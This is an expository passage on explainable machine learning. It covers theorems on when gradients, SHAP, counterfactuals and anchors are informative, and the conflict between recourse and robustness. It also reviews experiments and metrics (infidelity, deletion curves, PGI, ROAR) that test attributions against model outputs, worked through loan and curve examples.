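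Günther and colleagues start from a class of functions F, which represents what the reader already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree. Learning the model's output at x narrows F to the functions that give this output at x. Learning the explanation narrows it again, to the functions that give both this output and this explanation. They then draw n inputs at random and, for each of these two narrowed sets, list every combination of outputs that its functions can produce on those inputs. The explanation is informative if the second list has a positive probability of being shorter than the first.

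If the applicant with a salary of $75,000, a balance of $25,000 and a score of 200,000 knows only that the model is linear, infinitely many models fit her score. The gradient, 1 for salary and 5 for balance, leaves exactly one, so it is as informative as an explanation can be. If the lender had already published those two weights, the gradient would rule out no further models and would be uninformative. An explanation that only repeated her score would also be uninformative.

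An attribution can rule out some functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree is flat between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For an applicant who earns $50,000, a zero gradient excludes trees that split at exactly $50,000. But moving such a split slightly gives a tree that is consistent with the zero gradient and makes the same predictions for any finite set of randomly drawn applicants, so the gradient is uninformative about trees.

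The first version of the framework, from 2025, measured the narrowing by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of functions can fit random labels. An explanation that is informative by that measure is also informative under the current definition, but the converse does not always hold. The current definition is easier to satisfy, so proving that an explanation fails it is a stronger result.

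### Gradients need a limit on how fast the slope changes

Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. Suppose g is any differentiable function that matches the true model's output at x, and consider any finite set of other inputs. We can choose a ball around x that contains none of them, then build a new function that equals the true model near x, equals g outside the ball, and joins the two smoothly in between. This function has the correct gradient at x but gives g's outputs at all the other inputs. Since g was arbitrary, knowing the gradient at x doesn't rule out any combination of outputs at those inputs.

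Knowing that the output never changes faster than some fixed rate doesn't help. For that class, Günther and colleagues correct the gradient of g by adding a ripple much like the one in the table, made as low and narrow as needed. The class of all polynomials is also too rich, because for any finite set of points and any chosen gradient at x, some polynomial passes through those points and has that gradient.

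Gradients become informative once there is also a limit β on how much the slope can change per unit of distance. In one dimension, the proof rests on this bound:

|f(x + d) − f(x) − slope × d| ≤ (β/2) × d²

The bound also settles the earlier difficulty about the size of the change, because it guarantees that the slope gives the right direction for every move smaller than 2 × |slope| / β. On the curve 10x − x², the slope at x = 6 is −2 and β is 2, so the direction is right for moves smaller than 2. It fails for a downward move of exactly 2, because the output is 24 at both x = 6 and x = 4. The bound also places the output at x = 7 between 21 and 23, and the true value is 21. For the rippled flat model, β is 1,600 and the guarantee covers only moves smaller than 0.005.

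The negative result extends directly to anything computed from the gradient at x alone, such as gradient × input. SmoothGrad and LIME with continuous perturbations need a separate argument because they average over a continuous neighbourhood of inputs. A differentiable function can match any finite list of outputs and still rise or fall between the listed inputs by whatever amount gives the required scores. These methods are therefore also uninformative about differentiable functions in general.

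Averaging does help when the only irregularities are small. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative even for functions that stay within a small distance ε of a straight line, because a wiggle of that height can have any slope. But if LIME's noise is normal with standard deviation σ, such a wiggle can shift the slope of LIME's fitted line by at most 0.8 × ε/σ. For the third model in the table, with σ = 1, the fitted slope is within 0.008 of −4, while the gradient is 0. A developer who knows that a model is linear except for small wiggles therefore has reason to prefer LIME or SmoothGrad to the raw gradient.

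### SHAP and the depth of a tree

Unlike gradients, SHAP scores depend on outputs far from x, but for decision trees of any depth they still exclude no possible outputs at other inputs. With one feature, for example, if the reference inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average output of the curve is 16.7, and SHAP gives x = 6 a score of 24 − 16.7 = +7.3. The reader already knew that the output was 24, so the score adds only that the average is 16.7. An average over a continuous range puts no limit on the outputs at any finite set of inputs, because outputs elsewhere in the range can make up the difference.

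With several features, an applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with her. If features vary continuously, randomly drawn applicants almost never share a value with her. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a separate tiny leaf, with any output, without changing her scores. A sum of one-feature trees can also give them any outputs without changing her scores, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a sum, up to a constant.

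Limiting the tree's depth changes the result, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves and each leaf has a single output. Once the applicant and the drawn inputs occupy all the leaves, there is little room left to adjust the tree, so some combinations of outputs no longer fit her SHAP scores. This happens after a handful of inputs for a tree of depth 3, but the argument needs about a million for a tree of depth 20.

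The negative result assumes that features vary continuously, but in credit data many applicants share the same housing status or number of children. When there are only finitely many possible inputs, each with some chance of occurring, a random sample can include all of them, and any explanation that rules out a single function counts as informative. Günther and colleagues prove a version of this for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid. SHAP is informative for these functions, even though they can be very irregular. It stops being informative if the functions' average output is known to be zero and the data lie only on the grid's diagonal, as when one feature always equals another. Interventional SHAP also uses outputs off the diagonal, which can vary freely without changing the prediction for any real person.

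### Arbitrary and nearest counterfactuals

It matters whether a counterfactual explanation comes with a guarantee that no closer input gets a different decision. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual weak if the reader knows only that it gets a different decision, and strong if it is the nearest input that does.

A weak counterfactual is uninformative for deep trees, continuous functions and differentiable functions. Each of these classes contains a function that matches the applicant's score, the counterfactual's score and any finite set of scores for other inputs. The reader therefore learns the model's output for the counterfactual but can infer nothing about its outputs for neighbouring inputs.

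There are two ways to make a weak counterfactual informative. One is a limit on the depth of the tree, because the counterfactual then uses up one of the leaves. In a tree with a single split, for instance, her refusal takes one leaf and the approved counterfactual takes the other, so every refused applicant must have her exact score. The other is to publish the counterfactual's score together with a limit L on how fast the output can change. The decision then stays the same within a distance of

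(counterfactual's score − threshold) / L

The counterfactual x = 5 scores 25 on the curve, and the approval threshold is 24.75. The steepest slope between 0 and 10 is 10, so approval is guaranteed within 0.025 of x = 5. The lender approves everything within 0.5. The guarantee is correct, but its range is twenty times narrower than the real one because it assumes the steepest slope everywhere.

A strong counterfactual is informative for all of these classes, however complicated the model. The lender refuses every input closer to the applicant than the nearest approved one, including inputs that change several features at once. In the loan example, with distances scaled by $20,000 for salary and $5,000 for balance, the nearest approved form has $5,000 more in the bank and is at distance 1. Raising the salary by $10,000 and the balance by $2,000 gives a form at distance 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the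 applicant knows this would not be enough. The lender does refuse this form, which scores 220,000.

However, the region around the applicant contains only refusals. A strong counterfactual shows her which changes are too small, but to plan her finances she needs to know which larger changes would work, and it gives her only one. Most search methods also can't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest.

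Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, show a similar divide. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above $60,000 and debt below $5,000", together with its precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the applicant. A rule with 100% precision is informative for trees of any depth, because every input in the region it covers gets the same decision. A rule with lower precision is uninformative for deep trees, because the exceptions could include any finite set of inputs.

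### How much weight the word "informative" can bear

The result for anchors also shows how strict the definition is. If a rule has a precision of 99%, the probability that ten random inputs satisfying it all get the same decision is about 90%. Most people would find that useful, but the framework classes the rule as uninformative because every combination of decisions is still possible. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only what an explanation excludes with certainty, and leave arguments from high probability to later work. Their negative theorems therefore do not show that a gradient or a SHAP score is a poor guide to a typical trained model.

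The proofs do show that collecting more explanations does not solve the problem. Any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or weak counterfactuals at randomly chosen inputs leaves the same classes of functions unrestricted. A model can fit each additional explanation by changing its outputs in another small region. People who average SHAP values over a dataset to understand a model as a whole rely on the model being well behaved between the inputs they have explained.

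The positive theorems need equal caution, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model's behaviour only in a tiny neighbourhood. If β were 1,000 instead of 2, the gradient of −2 at x = 6 would still be informative, but it would guarantee the direction of the output's change only for moves smaller than 0.004. Günther and colleagues say informativeness is necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient. They see little harm in uninformative explanations when a developer is exploring data or debugging code, but they worry about decisions on loans or diagnoses, where a recipient may act on a conclusion that the explanation doesn't support.

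### An applicant between two routes to approval

Attributions have another limit that even full knowledge of the model would not remove. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that two reasonable demands on an attribution, that it provide recourse and that it be robust, can conflict when different applicants need to move in opposite directions.

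The first requirement is recourse sensitivity. Each applicant can change her features by up to some maximum distance. If a change within that distance would get her the outcome she wants, her scores must point in the direction of such a change. She could then get that outcome by changing her features in proportion to the scores, provided she moved the right distance. Any successful direction will do, and the size of the scores doesn't matter. If no change within the maximum distance would work, the scores can be anything.

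The second requirement is robustness, meaning that the scores vary continuously with the input. Two almost identical applicants should not receive very different explanations.

Suppose a lender approves loans with terms of up to 4 years or at least 8 years, and its model scores a term of x years as (x − 6)², with a threshold of 4. Applicants can change the term by up to 3 years. An applicant who asks for 4.5 years can get approval only by shortening the term, so the attribution must be negative, while one who asks for 7.5 years can get it only by lengthening the term, so the attribution must be positive. Everyone in between can reach at least one of the approved ranges, so no attribution may be zero. But an attribution that varies continuously from negative to positive must pass through zero. For this model, therefore, no attribution method can both vary continuously and show every applicant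 who can get approval which way to change the term.

The methods fail in different ways. The table shows what happens to three applicants.

| Method | Term of 5.99 years | Term of 6 years | Term of 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or SmoothGrad | −0.02 | 0 | +3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | −36.0 | −36 | −33.75 |
| Nearest counterfactual, as a change in x | −1.99 | −2 or +2 | +0.5 |

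The gradient and SmoothGrad vary continuously but give the applicant in the middle a score of zero, as if the term did not matter. A line fitted to evenly spread samples around 6 years is also flat. Integrated Gradients varies continuously too, but it implies that an applicant with a term of 7.5 years should shorten it, and he would need to cut 3.5 years to be approved, which is more than he can manage. The nearest counterfactual always leads to approval but changes abruptly at 6 years. An applicant with a term of 5.99 years should shorten it by 1.99 years, while one with a term of 6.01 years should lengthen it by 1.99.

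Fokkema and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, such as crossing a threshold or raising a score by 10%. The theorem applies to every attribution method, including counterfactuals written as a list of changes, but it proves only that some models cause the conflict.

Fokkema and colleagues expect this conflict in most models of practical interest, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with one squared feature. It arises along a line whenever the applicants who can succeed by moving left and those who can succeed by moving right overlap without either group containing the other. In the loan example, applicants with terms between 5 and 7 years can succeed by moving in either direction. If applicants could change the term by only 1.5 years, nobody between 5.5 and 6.5 years would have any recourse,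 and the score could pass through zero there without misleading anyone.

They illustrate it with a photo check that one of them encountered when applying for a Dutch public transport card. Their simplified model accepts a photograph if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. For one rejected photograph, the gradient and the automatic version of LIME correctly showed that the background should be darker relative to the person. For another, every method they tried gave a uniform map. LIME with hand-drawn regions gave all the pixels the same large positive score, SHAP a tiny negative one, and the gradient-based methods zero. Brightening or darkening every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these maps would have helped, although darkening only the background would have worked.

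The failure that the theorem describes can be confined to a single input. In the loan example, SmoothGrad never points the wrong way, and it gives no direction only at exactly 6 years. The problem is wider in practice, because scores near 6 years are close to zero. At 6.01 years the slope is 0.02, and a reader who takes a small score to mean a small effect would miss that two more years lead to approval. Nearest counterfactuals jump only at inputs where two of them are equally near. Such inputs are rare in a mathematical sense, but everyone close to one has near neighbours who get very different advice.

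The conflict disappears when the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. The nearest approved input is then unique and changes continuously with the applicant's input. The region is convex for the lender that adds salary to five times the balance, and for the curve with approval between 4.5 and 5.5. It is not convex for the two ranges of loan terms, because a term of 6 years is rejected but lies between two approved terms.

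For other models, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse ahead of robustness, since advice that varies smoothly is useless if it doesn't work. They also suggest returning a set of explanations rather than one. The applicant with a term of 5.99 years would learn that she can shorten it by 1.99 years or lengthen it by 2.01, and the applicant with 6.01 years would get almost the same two options. An option would still appear suddenly when it comes within reach, as a term of 8 years does for someone at 5 years, but her other option wouldn't change. This is a reason to offer diverse sets of counterfactuals, such as those from DiCE, besides giving people a choice.

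A more abstract feature could also explain the decision. In the loan example, all the applicants could receive the same explanation, that the term must differ from 6 years by at least 2. Finding such a feature requires knowing the shape of the model, so this approach is closer to a description written by someone who understands the model than to an automatic method.

### Publishing where an explanation holds

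The positive theorems suggest a remedy that doesn't require changing the model. If an explanation is informative only when the reader knows something about how the model behaves nearby, the provider can work out that information and publish it. Günther and colleagues prove that this works for gradients. Over functions whose rate of change is bounded, a gradient is uninformative by itself, but it becomes informative if the provider adds a radius r and a bound on how much the gradient changes per unit of distance within that radius. For the curve, the provider could state that the slope at 6 is −2 and changes by at most 2 per unit between 4 and 8. The reader could then work out that the output at x = 7 lies between 21 and 23.

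Explanation cards apply the same idea to explanations for the public. Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026 that providers attach a statement of which conclusions an explanation supports and which it doesn't. In their example, a 32-year-old applicant saving towards a balance of $14,000 assumes monotonicity and stability of the counterfactual. The card for a counterfactual covers both assumptions and a third, that the same change would work for similar applicants.

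Each assumption becomes a claim that the provider can check against the model. A counterfactual is stable if it lies inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, throughout which the model approves:

f(x) ≥ t for every x between the limits

The limits can be infinite, which covers features that make no difference. Monotonicity in a feature means that raising that feature from any point in such a region never leads to a refusal. For the third assumption, the provider looks for a box around the applicant's own features in which everyone is currently refused and everyone would be approved after making the same change.

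The example is a decision tree, trained on German credit data, that rejects an applicant without savings. Under the counterfactual, she would be approved if she opened a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount would also work, provided that she does not open a checking account, and her housing and other loans make no difference. The card also lists two things that could alter the decision, a new job and a change in her number of dependents. It shows that applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings get the same refusal and advice.

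An applicant could answer only one what-if question from the counterfactual alone. The card lets them answer every question about changes inside the box, including joint changes, and marks the range where those answers hold. Because the card describes part of the model directly, most of the new information comes from the box. An applicant who had only the box would know almost everything on the card about how to get approved.

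Cards also show when no such reading of a model is safe. If a random forest approves the counterfactual but refuses most inputs around it, the box will be tiny, and an accurate card must show that. Günther and colleagues stress that this moves responsibility to the provider, who can see the model, from the recipient, who cannot. They suggest that cards could help providers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which sometimes gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision.

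How easily a provider can produce a card depends on the model. Each leaf of a decision tree is already a box with a single output, so the provider can read its limits from the splits. This is harder for a forest, where the splits of different trees cut across one another, and for a neural network, which has no boxes to start from. Running the model at many points in a proposed box could reveal a refusal but could not rule one out, because any finite sample can miss a narrow region.

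Günther and colleagues also design a card for SHAP in medical diagnosis, where a doctor might want to know how a change in blood pressure would affect the prediction. Because the scores for one input are no guide to neighbouring inputs, the card presents several SHAP explanations and reports how stable they are. It also indicates whether the scores track the prediction, which they do only if the features do not interact strongly.

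## Computer experiments that check explanations against the model's own outputs

Most of the proofs concern the worst model in a large class, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often an explanation misleads about a network trained on ordinary data. In the most direct experiment for measuring this, a researcher uses a fixed rule to infer the answer to a counterfactual question from the attribution scores, runs the model on the changed inputs to get the correct answer, and counts how often the two answers match.

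When a model computes 10x − x², its output averages 24.7 for x between 5 and 6 and 22.7 for x between 6 and 7, so it is higher on average just below 6 than just above it. A reader who takes the sign of a score at x = 6 as the direction the output moves when x increases would get this right from the gradient, which is −2, but wrong from the SHAP score, which is +10.7.

### Direction and sensitivity on eight datasets

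Bilodeau and colleagues ran this kind of test on five tabular and three image datasets. The tables cover the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in E. coli and the age of abalone, a shellfish. The images are handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained the outputs for 20 test inputs. They tested every numerical feature in the tables but, to save computation, only ten sampled pixels in the images.

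The correct answers came from the 20 copies described in the first section, which vary one feature by up to 10% of its range. The direction was "up" if the half of the copies with the higher feature values had the higher average output. For sensitivity, a feature counted as influential if the output varied more across the copies than in 80% of the cases from 100 other inputs. An attribution score above some cut-off meant "up", and a score whose absolute value exceeded a cut-off meant "influential".

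A low cut-off detects more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tried 40 cut-offs and plotted the share of true cases detected against the share of false alarms, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing produces the diagonal of this plot, and a perfect rule reaches the top left corner.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no better on others. On images, every method performed close to guessing. The results were similar for changes covering from 1% to 50% of a feature's range.

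Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a slope to remain a good guide across the whole range of changes. The settings also helped the local methods. Their version of LIME fitted a line to inputs with normal noise added, so its scores were slopes, unlike those of the standard software, which bins features. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3 on features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If a feature spans five standard deviations, 10% of its range is 0.5, so LIME's neighbourhood was about the size of the changes in the question. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that LIME gives the right direction with its default settings.

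### Why the baseline mattered

Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum than when it set every feature to its average. The formula suggests a reason. A feature's score is its value minus its baseline value, times the average slope along the path from the baseline to the input. That difference is never negative when the baseline is the minimum, so the score has the same sign as the average slope. An average baseline reverses the sign for any value below the average.

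Suppose salary has a weight of 1 and the loan applicant earns $75,000. Her salary gets a score of +55,000 with a baseline of $20,000, but −15,000 with the average salary of $90,000 as the baseline. Raising her salary helps in both cases. Even the better baseline often did little better than guessing. The average slope over a long path can also differ from the slope near the input.

SHAP scores have the same ambiguity, so this experiment's rule for reading them would fail about half the time even for a linear model. The impossibility theorem covers every rule for reading the scores, but the experiment tried only cut-offs on the score. The experiment is good evidence against the common reading, but weaker evidence that SHAP scores from trained networks contain nothing useful about direction.

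*InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly replies that the tests concern a model's behaviour over an interval, while a SHAP value describes a single point. It adds that all the tests are easy to answer with the whole curve of a feature's SHAP values in an additive model. That is true, but the curve contains far more information than the one list of scores that a refused applicant receives. *InstaSHAP* also argues that SHAP's real limitation is how it handles interactions, which tests that change one feature at a time cannot reveal.

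A feature may also have a high SHAP score but no single direction of effect. *φ-Table* (2025) ran an experiment on a known function whose features included two with straight-line effects, one with a symmetric curved effect, a pair that interact, and several that are correlated, redundant or pure noise. It ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value and fitted a linear model to find directions for the top ones. Over 100 repetitions, the fit always recovered the signs of the two straight-line features, but many of the other features that SHAP ranked highly had no clear direction. A developer can't tell from the ranking alone which features have a clear direction.

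### Whether the top-ranked features can flip a decision

Another common reading is that the highest-scoring features are the ones to change. Mothilal and colleagues tested this with counterfactuals on three datasets, covering incomes (8 features), LendingClub peer-to-peer loans (8 features) and German credit (20 features). They used LIME and SHAP to explain 200 outputs in each. For each of the three top-ranked features, they then measured its necessity (how often a search could flip the decision by changing only that feature) and its sufficiency (how much less often the search succeeded with that feature fixed). They used two search methods, DiCE and the original method from 2017.

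On the German credit data, necessity was at most 50% for each of the top three features and often below 30%. When the search could change only the 17 features outside the top three, it nearly always succeeded. Having 17 features to change gives the search more options than having one, but a search that could change all of the top three together also failed for some inputs when it had to find several counterfactuals. Sufficiency was close to zero on the income and German credit data because holding a top-ranked feature fixed hardly ever prevented a flip.

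LendingClub was different because one feature, the loan grade, dominates its data. The company bases this grade on the applicant's credit score and other factors. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to find one counterfactual.

The necessity of the grade dropped when the search had to find up to eight counterfactuals, partly because the measure counts only distinct ones. The grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six counterfactuals, or 75% of eight. Changing a yes-or-no feature alone can produce only one, or 12.5%. The results for a single counterfactual are therefore the fairest test of whether a feature can flip a decision.

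The rankings were somewhat informative, because higher-ranked features usually had higher necessity. The exception on the three small datasets was LIME's second-ranked feature for incomes, which was usually education. The order was less reliable in a larger model that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency department will admit a patient. Changing only LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only its first or second. In about 26% of cases, that third feature was the severity rating a nurse assigns on arrival.

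LIME and SHAP also disagreed with each other on the hospital model, where their average scores had almost no correlation. They had agreed closely on the two datasets with eight features. LIME ranked demographic features such as race and gender low, while DiCE changed them often. An analyst with only LIME's ranking might conclude that these features matter little to the model. Mothilal and colleagues caution that they may have weakened SHAP by computing it with a single baseline, the median of each feature, because using more was too slow.

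### Rankings as a search order

LIME and SHAP do better when the task is to choose which features to remove. In *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) used LIME and SHAP rankings to search for counterfactuals in three text datasets and ten datasets of behaviour, such as the films people watch or the pages they like. In their example, a model predicts from Sam's viewing history that he is male, and a counterfactual is a set of films whose removal from that history would change the prediction.

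Their procedure removes features one at a time, from the highest score down, until the model's decision changes or 30 features are gone. They compared it with random removal and with SEDC, an earlier search that needs no attribution and repeatedly extends the most promising set of removals. The table covers nonlinear models on four of the datasets and gives the median number of features each method had to remove in cases where LIME, SHAP and SEDC all succeeded.

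| Data | Features present per case | LIME | SHAP | SEDC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 63 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Facebook likes | 85 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Films watched (Movielens 1m) | 153 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Dating site (LibimSeTi) | 227 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 22 |

Across the 13 datasets, the search found a counterfactual for 93% of cases with LIME's ranking, 91% with SHAP's and 89% with SEDC. SHAP failed mainly on a fraud dataset, where it scored every feature zero in a quarter of the cases. Increasing its sample from 5,000 altered inputs to 7,000 solved this.

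LIME and SHAP suit this task because they compute their scores from removals, and removal is the only change to consider when each feature is either present or absent. A poor ranking leads to a longer list of films, but not to a false claim that the decision would change, because Ramon and colleagues ran the model after every removal. The rankings save some searching but don't replace it, and SEDC, which doesn't use them, was usually faster and about as good.

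A newer experiment found a similar benefit in predicting the direction of effects inside a network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. On 100 sentences, it compared the features' SHAP scores with the effect of switching each feature off. Scores computed for the sentence itself predicted the direction of the effects better than scores averaged over many sentences. They also seemed to predict the size of the effects better, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence. Because the experiment changed internal features, it provides little evidence about the effects of changing the text.

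### Error in a neighbourhood, and infidelity

Researchers who propose a new attribution method seldom directly test a specific what-if question. They usually report general measures of fidelity. These measures also require running the model on changed inputs, so each one in effect tests some what-if question, and it tends to favour methods that compute their scores from the same kind of change.

The simplest measure applies to explanations that approximate the model f by a linear function g:

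surrogate error = average over altered inputs x′ of (f(x′) − g(x′))²

It measures how well g predicts the output when the features change as they do in the altered inputs. The choice of those inputs can determine which explanation has the lower error. At x = 6, the curve's tangent line is 36 − 2x. The line 4x has the average slope that Integrated Gradients uses from a baseline of 0. Over the inputs 5, 6 and 7, the tangent has an error of 0.7 and the line 4x has an error of 24.7. Over 0, 2, 4 and 6, the tangent's error is 392 and the error of 4x is 32.

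Han and colleagues point out that the explanation fitted to a neighbourhood has, by definition, the lowest error there. They add that, as far as they know, implementations of LIME do not set aside any altered inputs to check the fit. An error computed on the same few samples used for fitting could be misleadingly low.

Infidelity, defined in the first section, is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. Of the standard measures, it comes closest to testing whether an explanation predicts how much the output would change. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the measure and worked out which explanation has the lowest infidelity for each kind of alteration to the input.

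| Alteration used for scoring | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time, by a tiny amount | Gradient |
| One feature at a time, set to zero | Occlusion |
| Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| All features moved to a baseline together | Any complete method, such as Integrated Gradients |

The methods in the last three rows give amounts rather than slopes, so one must first divide each score by the distance the feature moves. For example, in the earlier model that returns the smaller of two features, setting either feature to zero at the input (1, 3) lowers the output by 1. Occlusion scores both features 1. Dividing by the feature values gives 1 and 1/3, which predict both drops exactly. The gradient, 1 and 0, misses the second drop and has an infidelity of 0.5. For small changes, the gradient is more accurate. Raising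 the second feature by 0.1 has no effect on the output, as the gradient predicts, but the rescaled occlusion scores predict a rise of 0.03.

Yeh and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength because a user can choose meaningful alterations and even derive a new explanation from them. It also helps with what-if questions, provided that the user chooses the alterations. For an applicant considering a raise of up to $10,000, the right alterations are raises in that range.

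### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion are the most popular measures for images. Both use only the order of the scores:

deletion score = average over k of f(x with its k highest-scored features replaced)

insertion score = average over k of f(baseline with the k highest-scored features of x restored)

A low deletion score is good because it means the output falls quickly as the top-ranked features are removed. A high insertion score means that restoring a few features is enough to bring the output back. Both metrics measure the effect of large joint changes towards a replacement value. They use the attribution scores only to rank the features, so they don't test whether raising a feature would increase the output, or by how much.

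A ranking can do well on deletion and still mislead an applicant. Suppose an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $10,000, and the lender adds the salary to five times the balance, for a total of 125,000. Setting the salary to zero and then the balance gives outputs of 125,000, 50,000 and 0, averaging 58,300. Starting with the balance gives 125,000, 75,000 and 0, averaging 66,700. Deletion favours the ranking that puts salary first because its average is lower, although an extra dollar of balance adds five times as much to the output as an extra dollar of salary.

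Interactions between features can also make the effect of a joint change differ from the effects of single changes. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes-or-no features that returns 20 for one input. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution with these scores correctly predicts the effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity for such removals is zero. But removing its two top features together lowers the output by only 14. A second attribution, with scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3, is wrong about the effect of removing each feature alone, yet removing its two top features together lowers the output by 19. The second attribution therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, which amounts to one point on a deletion curve.

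The choice of replacement can also determine which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages over random masks, get the best deletion scores when features are set to zero. Gradients and SmoothGrad score best when uniform noise is added instead. The rankings differ because setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while the effect of adding noise depends only on the weight.

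They found the same instability in a large image classifier, ResNet50. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using replacements such as noise, a single colour, local averages and shuffled pixels. The methods' deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement, so a developer could make a preferred method look good by choosing a replacement that favours it.

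Some methods now optimise these curves directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that ranks features to get good insertion and deletion scores, and evaluates it on 1,000 images using the difference between those scores. The evaluation uses two kinds of replacement because earlier work found that the curves are sensitive to such settings. Success on this test would show that the optimisation works, but would not be independent evidence that the ranking can be used to answer other questions about the model.

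### Output gaps after perturbing the top features

For tables of numbers, researchers often use two measures from *OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for evaluating explanations. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) are

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| when x′ adds noise to the k highest-scored features

PGU = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| when x′ adds noise to all the other features

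A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. These measures test whether the output changes at all when a typical amount of noise is added to a group of features. Both use the absolute value of the change, which removes its direction, so an attribution with the wrong sign does as well as one with the right sign.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) illustrates how much PGI depends on the amount of noise. Its example model returns 1 if x₁ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and never uses x₂. For the input (2, 2), an explanation that ranks x₁ first should score higher than one that ranks x₂ first. But if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, x₁ almost never drops below 0, so both explanations get a PGI of about zero. With a standard deviation of 2, x₁ drops below 0 about 16% of the time, and the first explanation scores higher.

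The paper treats this as a defect, since choosing the right width seems to require already knowing the correct explanation. This is less of a problem for what-if questions, because the width should come from how much the person can change x₁. For someone who can change it by at most 1, a gap of zero is the correct answer.

Han and colleagues ran a similar test on real data. They explained 100 outputs of a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then either set the lowest-ranked features to zero or added normally distributed noise to them. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were best at identifying features that made little difference. When they added noise, gradients and SmoothGrad were best. They found the same pattern for the highest-ranked features and on a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. A study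 that reports only one kind of change can therefore make either group of methods look more faithful.

### Unrealistic inputs

Replacing features often creates inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph with half its pixels grey or an applicant aged 22 with 30 years in the same job. The model's output for such an input is still a fact about the model, but it is hard to interpret. If a classifier becomes less confident when a grey square covers a dog's head, its confidence may have dropped because the head was evidence for a dog or because the grey square itself affected the output.

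Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the network. They found that 80% of the insertion score comes from images far outside the normal range, while 80% of the deletion score comes from more ordinary ones. This helps explain why the ranking of methods by insertion was more stable. Insertion starts from an image made up entirely of the replacement and gives a high score to any method that quickly makes the image look normal again, whatever the replacement.

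A replacement should also contain no evidence for any class. Most of the replacements that Picard and colleagues tested failed this check, because the network confidently assigned a class even to images made up entirely of the replacement. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which optimises attribution maps for the insertion curve, similarly reports that completely black inputs can produce high confidence.

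None of the existing replacements removed the information in an image while keeping it realistic, even when a separate model painted over the gaps. Picard and colleagues propose generating an image for each network that produces no activity in the layer before the output. This improves the trade-off but moves the test further from any change a person would ask about.

What-if questions about small, realistic changes largely avoid this problem. To find out how a $10,000 raise would change the output, one can run the model on the application with the salary increased by $10,000, without deciding how to represent a missing salary.

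### What retraining measures instead

A well-known way to deal with unrealistic inputs is to train a new model on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the top-ranked features from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Since the new network has seen altered images during training, a drop in accuracy should mean the removed features contained useful information.

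An artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, shows the benefit of retraining. Suppose a ranking removes the 12 useless features first. With retraining, accuracy stays the same until removal passes 75% and reaches the informative features. Without retraining, accuracy can fall earlier just because the inputs have become unusual.

Because ROAR retrains the model, it no longer tests the model being explained. Suppose a lender's data include a salary and a tax record that always show the same figure, and the lender's model uses only the salary. If the salary is removed, a new model can learn to use the tax record and be just as accurate. ROAR's results would then suggest that salary is unimportant, even though changing it on the form would change the original model's output. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that accuracy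 may hold up because inputs are redundant, and recommends measuring it at several levels of removal to detect this.

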